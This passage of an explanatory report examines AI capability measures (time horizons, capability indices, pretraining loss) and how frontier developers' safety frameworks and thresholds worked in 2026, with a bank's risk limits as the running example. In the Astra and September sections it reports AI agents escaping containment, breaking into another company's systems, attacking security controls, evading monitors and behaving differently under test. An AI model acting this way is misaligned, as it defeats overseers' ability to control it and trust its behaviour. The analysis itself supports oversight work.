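Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of a little over an hour, but 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds.

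The 99% figure is an extrapolation. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether the bank's agent should pay refunds unsupervised, where even one mistake in 50 matters. It is more useful for assessing attackers, who can fail half the time and try again.

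The estimates are also imprecise. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, based on about 230 tasks. The choice of tasks alone often shifts such an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Without the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. As a test, METR also changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results but lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper.

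A new set of tasks can also change the time-horizon estimates for old models. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model similarly changed the measured risk of an unchanged portfolio. A limit based on a time horizon should therefore specify the version of the task set.

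The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more dependable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a plausible error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that factor equals almost five months of progress.

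Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The gains are nearly equal outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, so the doubling arithmetic still works for a trigger set at many hours.

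### METR's update of November 2026

By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from harder tests and reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

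Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

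Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a week, and that the length of such tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

An estimate of one week means about 40 working hours. If it is as uncertain as METR's earlier estimates often were, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours. Long tasks make the problem worse because they take so much skilled work to time. Having two experts complete each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. Testers can estimate the times instead, but METR found that only about 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. A bank with a trigger at 35 hours can't tell from such an estimate whether models have passed it. Since a missed alarm would harm the bank far more than an unnecessary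 review, the bank should assume that they have.

The weak results on judgment make time horizon a better measure for some limits than for others. It is more useful for a limit on hacking, because an attacker's program can check for itself whether it has broken into a server. Deciding whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund is closer to grading an argument, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent will decide well.

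### Many benchmarks in one score

A single benchmark becomes useless once most models score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as easier ones fill up. Epoch AI uses a simple statistical model similar to those of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, a system's expected score on a benchmark is

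s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Two systems can then be compared even if nobody has run them on the same benchmark.

The formula also shows how a benchmark becomes less informative as systems surpass its difficulty. If α is 0.1, a system that improves from the benchmark's difficulty to 10 points above it should raise its score from 50% to 73%. An equal gain in capability, from 40 points above to 50, should raise the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

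The published scores are fairly precise. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. The top score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year, so that interval covers less than three months of progress. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. It warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which open-weight developers may do more aggressively.

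For a board, the larger weakness is that the index is general. A rise of ten points might come from mathematics or from cybersecurity, and only a rise from cybersecurity makes the patching deadline unsafe. The bank can treat a rise as a reason to look at more specific tests, but it can't use the index to set the new deadline.

### Pretraining loss and the proposed common limits

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so people often use the two terms interchangeably.

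On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models on internal code kept out of their training. He knew the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

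Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expected more of them when loss reached about 0.68 to 0.7. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. This might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

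The proposal is urgent if the recent trend holds. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, illustrate this well.

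| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's scores rest mostly on private benchmarks and are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains. However, Epoch AI's public index also puts o3 a little over four points above o1.

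Kaplan also objected that developers could game perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company training a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, so it would pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but probably not every subtler version.

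Reported losses can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, a company that divides the file into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0, while one that divides it into 1,300 reports 0.77. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Kaplan also noted that each company uses its own code as the test. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared dataset.

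Kaplan's last objection, which The Rupture Brief (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, was that the shift toward reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever earns rewards, which can include exploiting mistakes in the scoring. He preferred to track general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies.

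The two men disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had asked for loss "and other measurements", and had acknowledged that loss does not capture advances made after pretraining. Given Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss alone would not work, but loss may still be useful alongside other measures. Larsen and colleagues supported even the simple version as a start. Boards should note their one reservation, that companies held at a limit would keep discovering better training methods and could use them all at once if the limit were lifted or someone broke it. Everyone outside those companies would then face a sudden jump in capabilities.

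A bank can't use loss as a trigger because it can't measure the loss of a commercial model, and nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models improved greatly. A trigger based on falling loss would not have alerted a bank to these improvements.

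### Tests of one dangerous ability

The measure closest to the harm is a direct test, such as those run on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks. The bank's patching deadline depends on whether attackers can break in, which is what models attempt in these tests. The results can still mislead in three ways.

A test saturates when nearly every strong model passes it, as the Astra models did on the institute's hardest network. Testers can then compare the models' cost and speed for a while, but they eventually need a harder test.

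Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. To avoid this, METR staff first try a model on a small practice set, choose the software that directs it (the harness), and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then run each task six times, check whether the model ran out of its computing allowance, and look for cheating. The process takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some notable models. A failed test therefore means that these testers, with this harness and budget, could not get the model to do the task. Booz Allen's weaker models closed much of the gap with stronger ones once they had a cheap harness.

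The third problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this to become more common. If a model behaves more carefully in a test than in real use, the results will be too favorable, and repeating the test won't correct them. The hypothetical bank can check for this by having staff review 100 randomly chosen real refunds. If the agent gets 1 in 100 test requests wrong but 1 in 10 real ones, the reviewers should find about ten mistakes instead of one.

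### One success and every success

The same model can look dangerous in an attacker's hands, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work, and still look too unreliable for a bank, which needs its agent to be right nearly every time.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task. At least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time, but all five will succeed only 3% of the time.

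An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. Its chances were roughly even only on the rest, though its overall success rate would suggest the same of every task.

Suppose the bank's agent makes one mistake in 50, but all the mistakes involve customers who claim that a branch manager promised them a refund. A fraudster who discovers this can succeed every time. The bank should group its test requests by type, repeat each one in different words, and base the refund cap on the group with the highest error rate instead of the average.

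The bank should base limits that concern attackers' AI on the best result any tester has obtained with ample supporting software and many attempts.

### What a buyer can measure

An organization that buys AI can measure how well a system does its own work, and should trust that result over a public score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from staff giving AI their messier tasks, but either way a public horizon is a poor guide to how a system will perform in a particular workplace.

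The bank's own trials need enough cases. To qualify for the $200 refund cap, a system may get no more than 1 in 500 test requests wrong, and staff send it 500 requests a day. A system with twice the permitted error rate would still make no more than one mistake on about 41% of days, so one good day is weak evidence that a system meets the limit. Over 30 days, the bank would expect 30 mistakes from a system exactly at the limit and 60 from one twice as bad, a difference it could easily detect. The bank should grant the $200 cap based on a month's results, but it can suspend the cap after one bad day.

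The bank can't run similar trials on attackers, and it can't safely or practically test whether a model helps with a serious crime. It depends on vendors and public testers for those measurements, and they may not be free to share what they know. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers.

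| Measure | Who can take the reading | Use in the bank's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR, for the models it chooses | Early trigger for the patching deadline |
| Capabilities index | Epoch AI, from published and its own results | General alarm that prompts a closer look |
| Pretraining loss | The developer | None, unless developers adopt common limits |
| Test of a dangerous ability | Government institutes, developers and specialist firms | Main trigger for the patching deadline |
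| Own task trials | The bank | The agent's refund caps |

When a vendor reports a score, the buyer can at least ask which version of the model it tested, what software and computing allowance the model had, whether the safeguards were on, and how many attempts the model had at each task. If the vendor won't answer, the buyer can't use the score in a limit.

### When sources disagree

Two sources often disagree because they measured different things, and an average of their results then measures neither. If a tester reports that a model can finish a week's work and a customer finds that it fails at hour-long tasks, both may be right. The bank should use the customer's kind of evidence to judge what its own agent can do, and the tester's kind to judge what attackers could do.

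A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. A bank that applied the lower figure to attackers could start work on faster patching that much too late. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so the delay might be longer.

If two testers measure the same ability in similar ways and disagree, the bank can let either result start a review but loosen a limit only when both results support it. It should choose the testers beforehand. Otherwise managers can pick the most convenient result afterward, much as Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed an assumption once their limit became inconvenient.

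### When the measure stops working

A limit that names a measure should say what happens when the measure fails. Without such a rule, the last valid reading tends to stay in the reports, and a bank can spend months below a trigger that models have already passed. For the hypothetical bank's time-horizon trigger, the rule could read:

1. The reading counts only up to the level that the tester considers reliable, and only for the named version of the tasks.
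2. If a model passes that level, or the tester publishes nothing for three months, the head of security declares the measure out of use within five working days.
3. From the last valid reading onward, the bank assumes that the horizon doubles every four months.
4. The head of security proposes a replacement within 60 days. Until the board approves it, the bank acts on whichever measure calls for the tighter limit.
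5. If there is no replacement after six months, the bank treats the trigger as having fired.

Under the fourth item, the same models should take both the old and new tests where possible, because a horizon of 18 hours on one set of tasks may not mean 18 hours on another. The rule for the bank's own agent can be simpler. If the daily test stops working, a person approves every refund until staff repair the test.

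METR added its 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A bank that applied this rule starting from 16 hours on that date would have reached its 18-hour trigger by the end of May, or a 35-hour trigger in late September. When METR's harder tests appeared on 20 November, the bank would have been assuming a horizon of about 49 hours, while METR's new estimate for GPT-6 Astra was roughly 40. Because its assumption was somewhat high, the bank would have shortened its patching deadline a little earlier than necessary.

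## Frontier AI developers as a test of capability thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted the first published policy that tied a developer's safeguards to what its AI models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These policies required little of the companies while their models were well below the capability thresholds. Since 2025 models have reached several of the thresholds, and the companies have responded with stronger safeguards, delayed releases and, at OpenAI, two pauses in training. They have also rewritten some of their promises, sometimes just as they were becoming burdensome.

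### Threshold, test and safeguard

METR compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

The thresholds are short descriptions in ordinary language. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets one for a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one for a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", if that uplift adds expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means help beyond what those actors could get without generative AI.

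OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with tools reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack on its own.

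| | Anthropic, Version 2.2 | OpenAI, Version 2 | Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A full assessment, if early tests can't rule out the ability | Automated tests, then work by experts if needed | Early-warning tests that should raise an alert before the threshold |
| Safeguard owed | A higher standard of security and protection against misuse | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Security measures, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
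| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Internal review councils |
| What prompts a new test | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | A new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use one, or an unexpected gain | A model's first release, then any material gain in performance |

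OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses requests, using the best supporting software the company has, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not just test scores, when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. A board committee oversees the decisions of OpenAI's leaders.

OpenAI compares the help a model gives a would-be maker of biological weapons with the help available from tools that existed in 2021. The fixed date keeps the threshold from drifting as models improve. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by five percentage points over the previous model, and the threshold were a rise of 20 points, the fourth model would cross it when compared with 2021. No model would cross it if testers compared each one only with its predecessor.

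Some signs that a model has crossed a capability threshold would come very late. One sign of Critical ability in AI self-improvement is that AI helps OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI would have built at least three generations by the time it could confirm this. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level.

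OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework's main text doesn't give a figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The top cyber threshold has nearly the same wording in both documents, although the two definitions of harm differ by a factor of at least a hundred in dollars. OpenAI therefore probably didn't calculate the threshold from either definition, although Koessler and colleagues would have advised doing so. Outsiders also can't easily tell when OpenAI has accepted more risk.

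### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold first had practical consequences in August 2026, with the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
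| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Found that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra with added safeguards |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run, and later paused other work on its most capable models |
| Early October | Resumed training without internet access |
| 18 November | Published safeguards for each stage from research to release |
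| 30 November | Proposed limits that all frontier developers would share |

OpenAI acted before it was certain. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its early conclusion after a few days of tests, announced it the next day, and then began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

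The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. Twice in 2026, OpenAI's agents got past controls that should have contained them, and the first time they broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to that break-in, which did not involve Astra. The threshold alone might have led to a shorter delay.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every run in which a model used tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said nobody was monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI had therefore decided what to monitor based on a wrong belief about what the model could do.

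OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it covers.

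### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI stopped some work and continued other work under stricter controls. It had defined stronger security requirements by 18 August, so it could argue that it had specified the standard and no longer needed to halt. On a stricter reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until the complete standard was ready. The September announcement describes many individual safeguards but doesn't set out a general Critical standard that an outsider could apply to the next model.

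In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced the revision on 18 August and two weeks later found that a model was Critical under the existing definition. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for training safeguards. The 2025 statement was a forecast, not a promise, but these events show that a review can start too late if it depends on anticipating a capability.

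Several kinds of test supported the finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. When experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found new flaws in each and combined them into working attacks.

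These examples cover fewer targets than the "many" systems in the threshold, so the finding depended on judgment. OpenAI had a commercial reason to reach the opposite conclusion, which makes the finding more believable. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra broke into a hardened network in every completed run, which also supports the finding.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning and two days after confirming that the model was Critical. The hypothetical bank needs about half a year to learn to install every critical fix within three and a half days. If it had started on the day of the warning, it would have been less than a month into that work when Astra was released. The safeguards on the public version would have given the bank more time.

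OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist people who try to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about eight tries for an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals, but only one or two with Sol. That is a large improvement, although a criminal could easily automate eight tries. OpenAI also has other safeguards, such as software that detects misuse and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky.

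The safeguards against the model's own misbehavior showed mixed results. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Its written reasoning revealed less incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

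The release therefore depended heavily on Astra's apparent tendency to stay within its limits. OpenAI calls this alignment its main protection, with monitoring as an extra layer. Tests of this tendency are weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Monitoring may also catch fewer of the mistakes these tests miss as models become more capable.

### An assumption fails in September

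OpenAI's second pause came after an agent found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the episode: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI stopped the training run. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports the restart. No capability threshold was involved. Because the assumption was written down, it was clear that the safety argument had failed. OpenAI kept a restriction in place while it reviewed the problem.

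A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It considered full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, a future goal. OpenAI's governance framework already included a similar idea for released models. When the company accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them.

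The November safeguards dealt with the failure more directly. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. The company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a person or an automatic system ordering a halt. That is much faster than August's half-hour alerts, but it doesn't include the time before the order is given. OpenAI also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

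### Anthropic's successive policies

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It also promised to retest them after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from other sources.

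According to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI's original framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred this to testing at every fourfold increase. One important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous one might emerge over a threefold increase or less. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase could train with almost four times the compute at which an ability appeared before testing for it. Testing at every doubling would reduce that to almost twice the compute.

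Both companies later changed their testing intervals. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests. In 2025, OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with tests tied mainly to new models and releases. It pointed out that reasoning methods could now produce new abilities with less training, which makes compute a worse guide to when a test is due.

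Anthropic's changes in 2025 tightened some requirements and loosened others. In March it added a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold for that level, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

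Anthropic was following its own policy here, which required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was still below it. The change to the security standard is harder to defend. Anthropic considered the change a narrow clarification, but the risk from insiders had not fallen in those eight days, and the company would soon have to meet the standard for the first time.

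In February 2026, version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's central promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry. In return, Anthropic offered a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of them open to outside review.

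Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and no company could meet the highest security standards without outside help. It also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Inconclusive tests are a reason to find better ones, but competition does not make a model any less dangerous.

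### When a competitor goes first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its requirements for a capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

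Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote, with a promise to tell the US government how serious the risk had become. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did.

There is a sensible case for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that finds zero-day exploits, a refusal by OpenAI's model does little to stop criminals and may mainly hinder defenders. A developer that kept every safeguard would lose customers to its careless rival without making the public much safer.

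Several developers can use the same argument, and their increases in risk add up. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four careful developers add 0.1% each, for a total of about 2.4%. If one of the four relaxes its safeguards until its model adds 0.4%, the total rises to 2.7%. The company might describe that increase as not meaningful, and its model still poses only a fifth of the risk of the careless developer's. If all four do this, the total reaches 3.6%, which is 50% higher than before. The FSB's warning to banks against basing limits strictly on their peers applies here too.

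*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) connects the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly, and mentions accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards to do so. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, even though the delay gave competitors an advantage.

### Do thresholds move when they bind?

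Critics accuse developers of keeping their limits only until those limits constrain them. The timing of some changes partly supports this charge. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it, and OpenAI announced a revision of its framework 11 days after Astra approached the Critical level. Lehman's managers also raised a limit while the bank was exceeding it. A different complaint, made in the forum post on OpenAI's original framework, was that some thresholds were too high from the start.

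The developers reply that they had to guess when they wrote the early thresholds, because in 2023 nobody had tested a model with abilities close to Astra's. A company that refused to correct those guesses would be following rules it knew to be wrong. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 support this reply, because the company added costly monitoring that its framework had not clearly required.

A revision can change what harm a developer accepts, how it measures and controls that harm, or only the wording. One sign that the accepted harm has changed is that the revision lets the developer do something riskier than before without new evidence that the risk is smaller.

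| Revision | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes its unused "low" and "medium" levels, 2025 | Wording | None |
| OpenAI moves political persuasion to other policies, 2025 | Accepted harm | Looser within the framework |
| OpenAI ties tests to models and releases instead of doublings of compute, 2025 | Method | Could be tighter or looser |
| OpenAI adds the competitor clause, 2025 | Accepted harm, if OpenAI uses it | Looser |
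| OpenAI extends monitoring and takes training offline, 2026 | Method | Tighter |
| Anthropic lengthens its test interval, 2024 | Method | Looser, in exchange for better tests |
| Anthropic adds a higher weapons threshold, 2025 | Method | More precise |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, 2025 | Accepted harm | Looser |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause, 2026 | Accepted harm | Looser, with more disclosure |

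Some of these classifications are debatable. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and it kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning. But persuasion could no longer hold up a release under the framework. Anthropic could argue that keeping its old promise to pause would have made the world more dangerous by letting others take the lead. Even if that is true, the company would still be accepting a risk from its own models that it had once ruled out.

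Developers' early ignorance explains the changes in method well. They learned that compute was a poor guide to ability and that some monitoring rules left gaps, so they changed their practice. But early ignorance doesn't explain the competitor clause or the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. In those cases, the main change was in what developers expected their rivals to do. The critics are therefore partly right. The main capability thresholds mostly stayed where they were, while the commitments attached to them weakened in some places and strengthened in others.

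OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is the clearest example. OpenAI did not change its wording when Astra crossed it. The threshold forced the company to pay for more security and probably delayed the release by some weeks, but didn't prevent it. The framework let OpenAI's own leaders decide when the safeguards were good enough.

### A limit for every developer

If competition weakens these promises, a limit shared by all the leading developers might hold better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed one in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people.

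*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles in OpenAI's proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on pretraining loss. It argues that cautious developers need common rules so that they don't fall behind, and says its own September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

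OpenAI did not choose a number for the first limit, but it suggested that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit may be close, because OpenAI had already found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade its monitors when asked to. Under such a limit, a company that improved its monitoring could go further than one that only built a stronger model.

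A shared limit would remove the excuse in the competitor clauses only if every developer near the frontier joined, because if one stayed out, the others would face the same pressure as before. A common threshold could also be wrong for everyone at once. The principles as reported allow for loosening it but don't cover what would tighten it, though developers have needed to do both since 2023.

The proposal doesn't specify who would check that companies complied or what would happen to one that didn't. It also leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which amounts to asking the public to set the risk appetite. Legislation could provide an inspector and a penalty, and OpenAI has separately said it wants to work with Congress on mandatory, capability-based national safety rules.

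## How to restate a limit without quietly raising the risk

A board that replaces an outdated limit may be re-deriving it, which means recalculating it from new facts so that the organization still gets the outcome the directors accepted. Or the board may be changing the outcome it accepts, usually by taking on more risk. Either way, the policy has a new number, and the minutes may record only that directors "revised the patching deadline". Some of the AI developers' revisions were hard to judge for this reason.

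### One deadline, several answers

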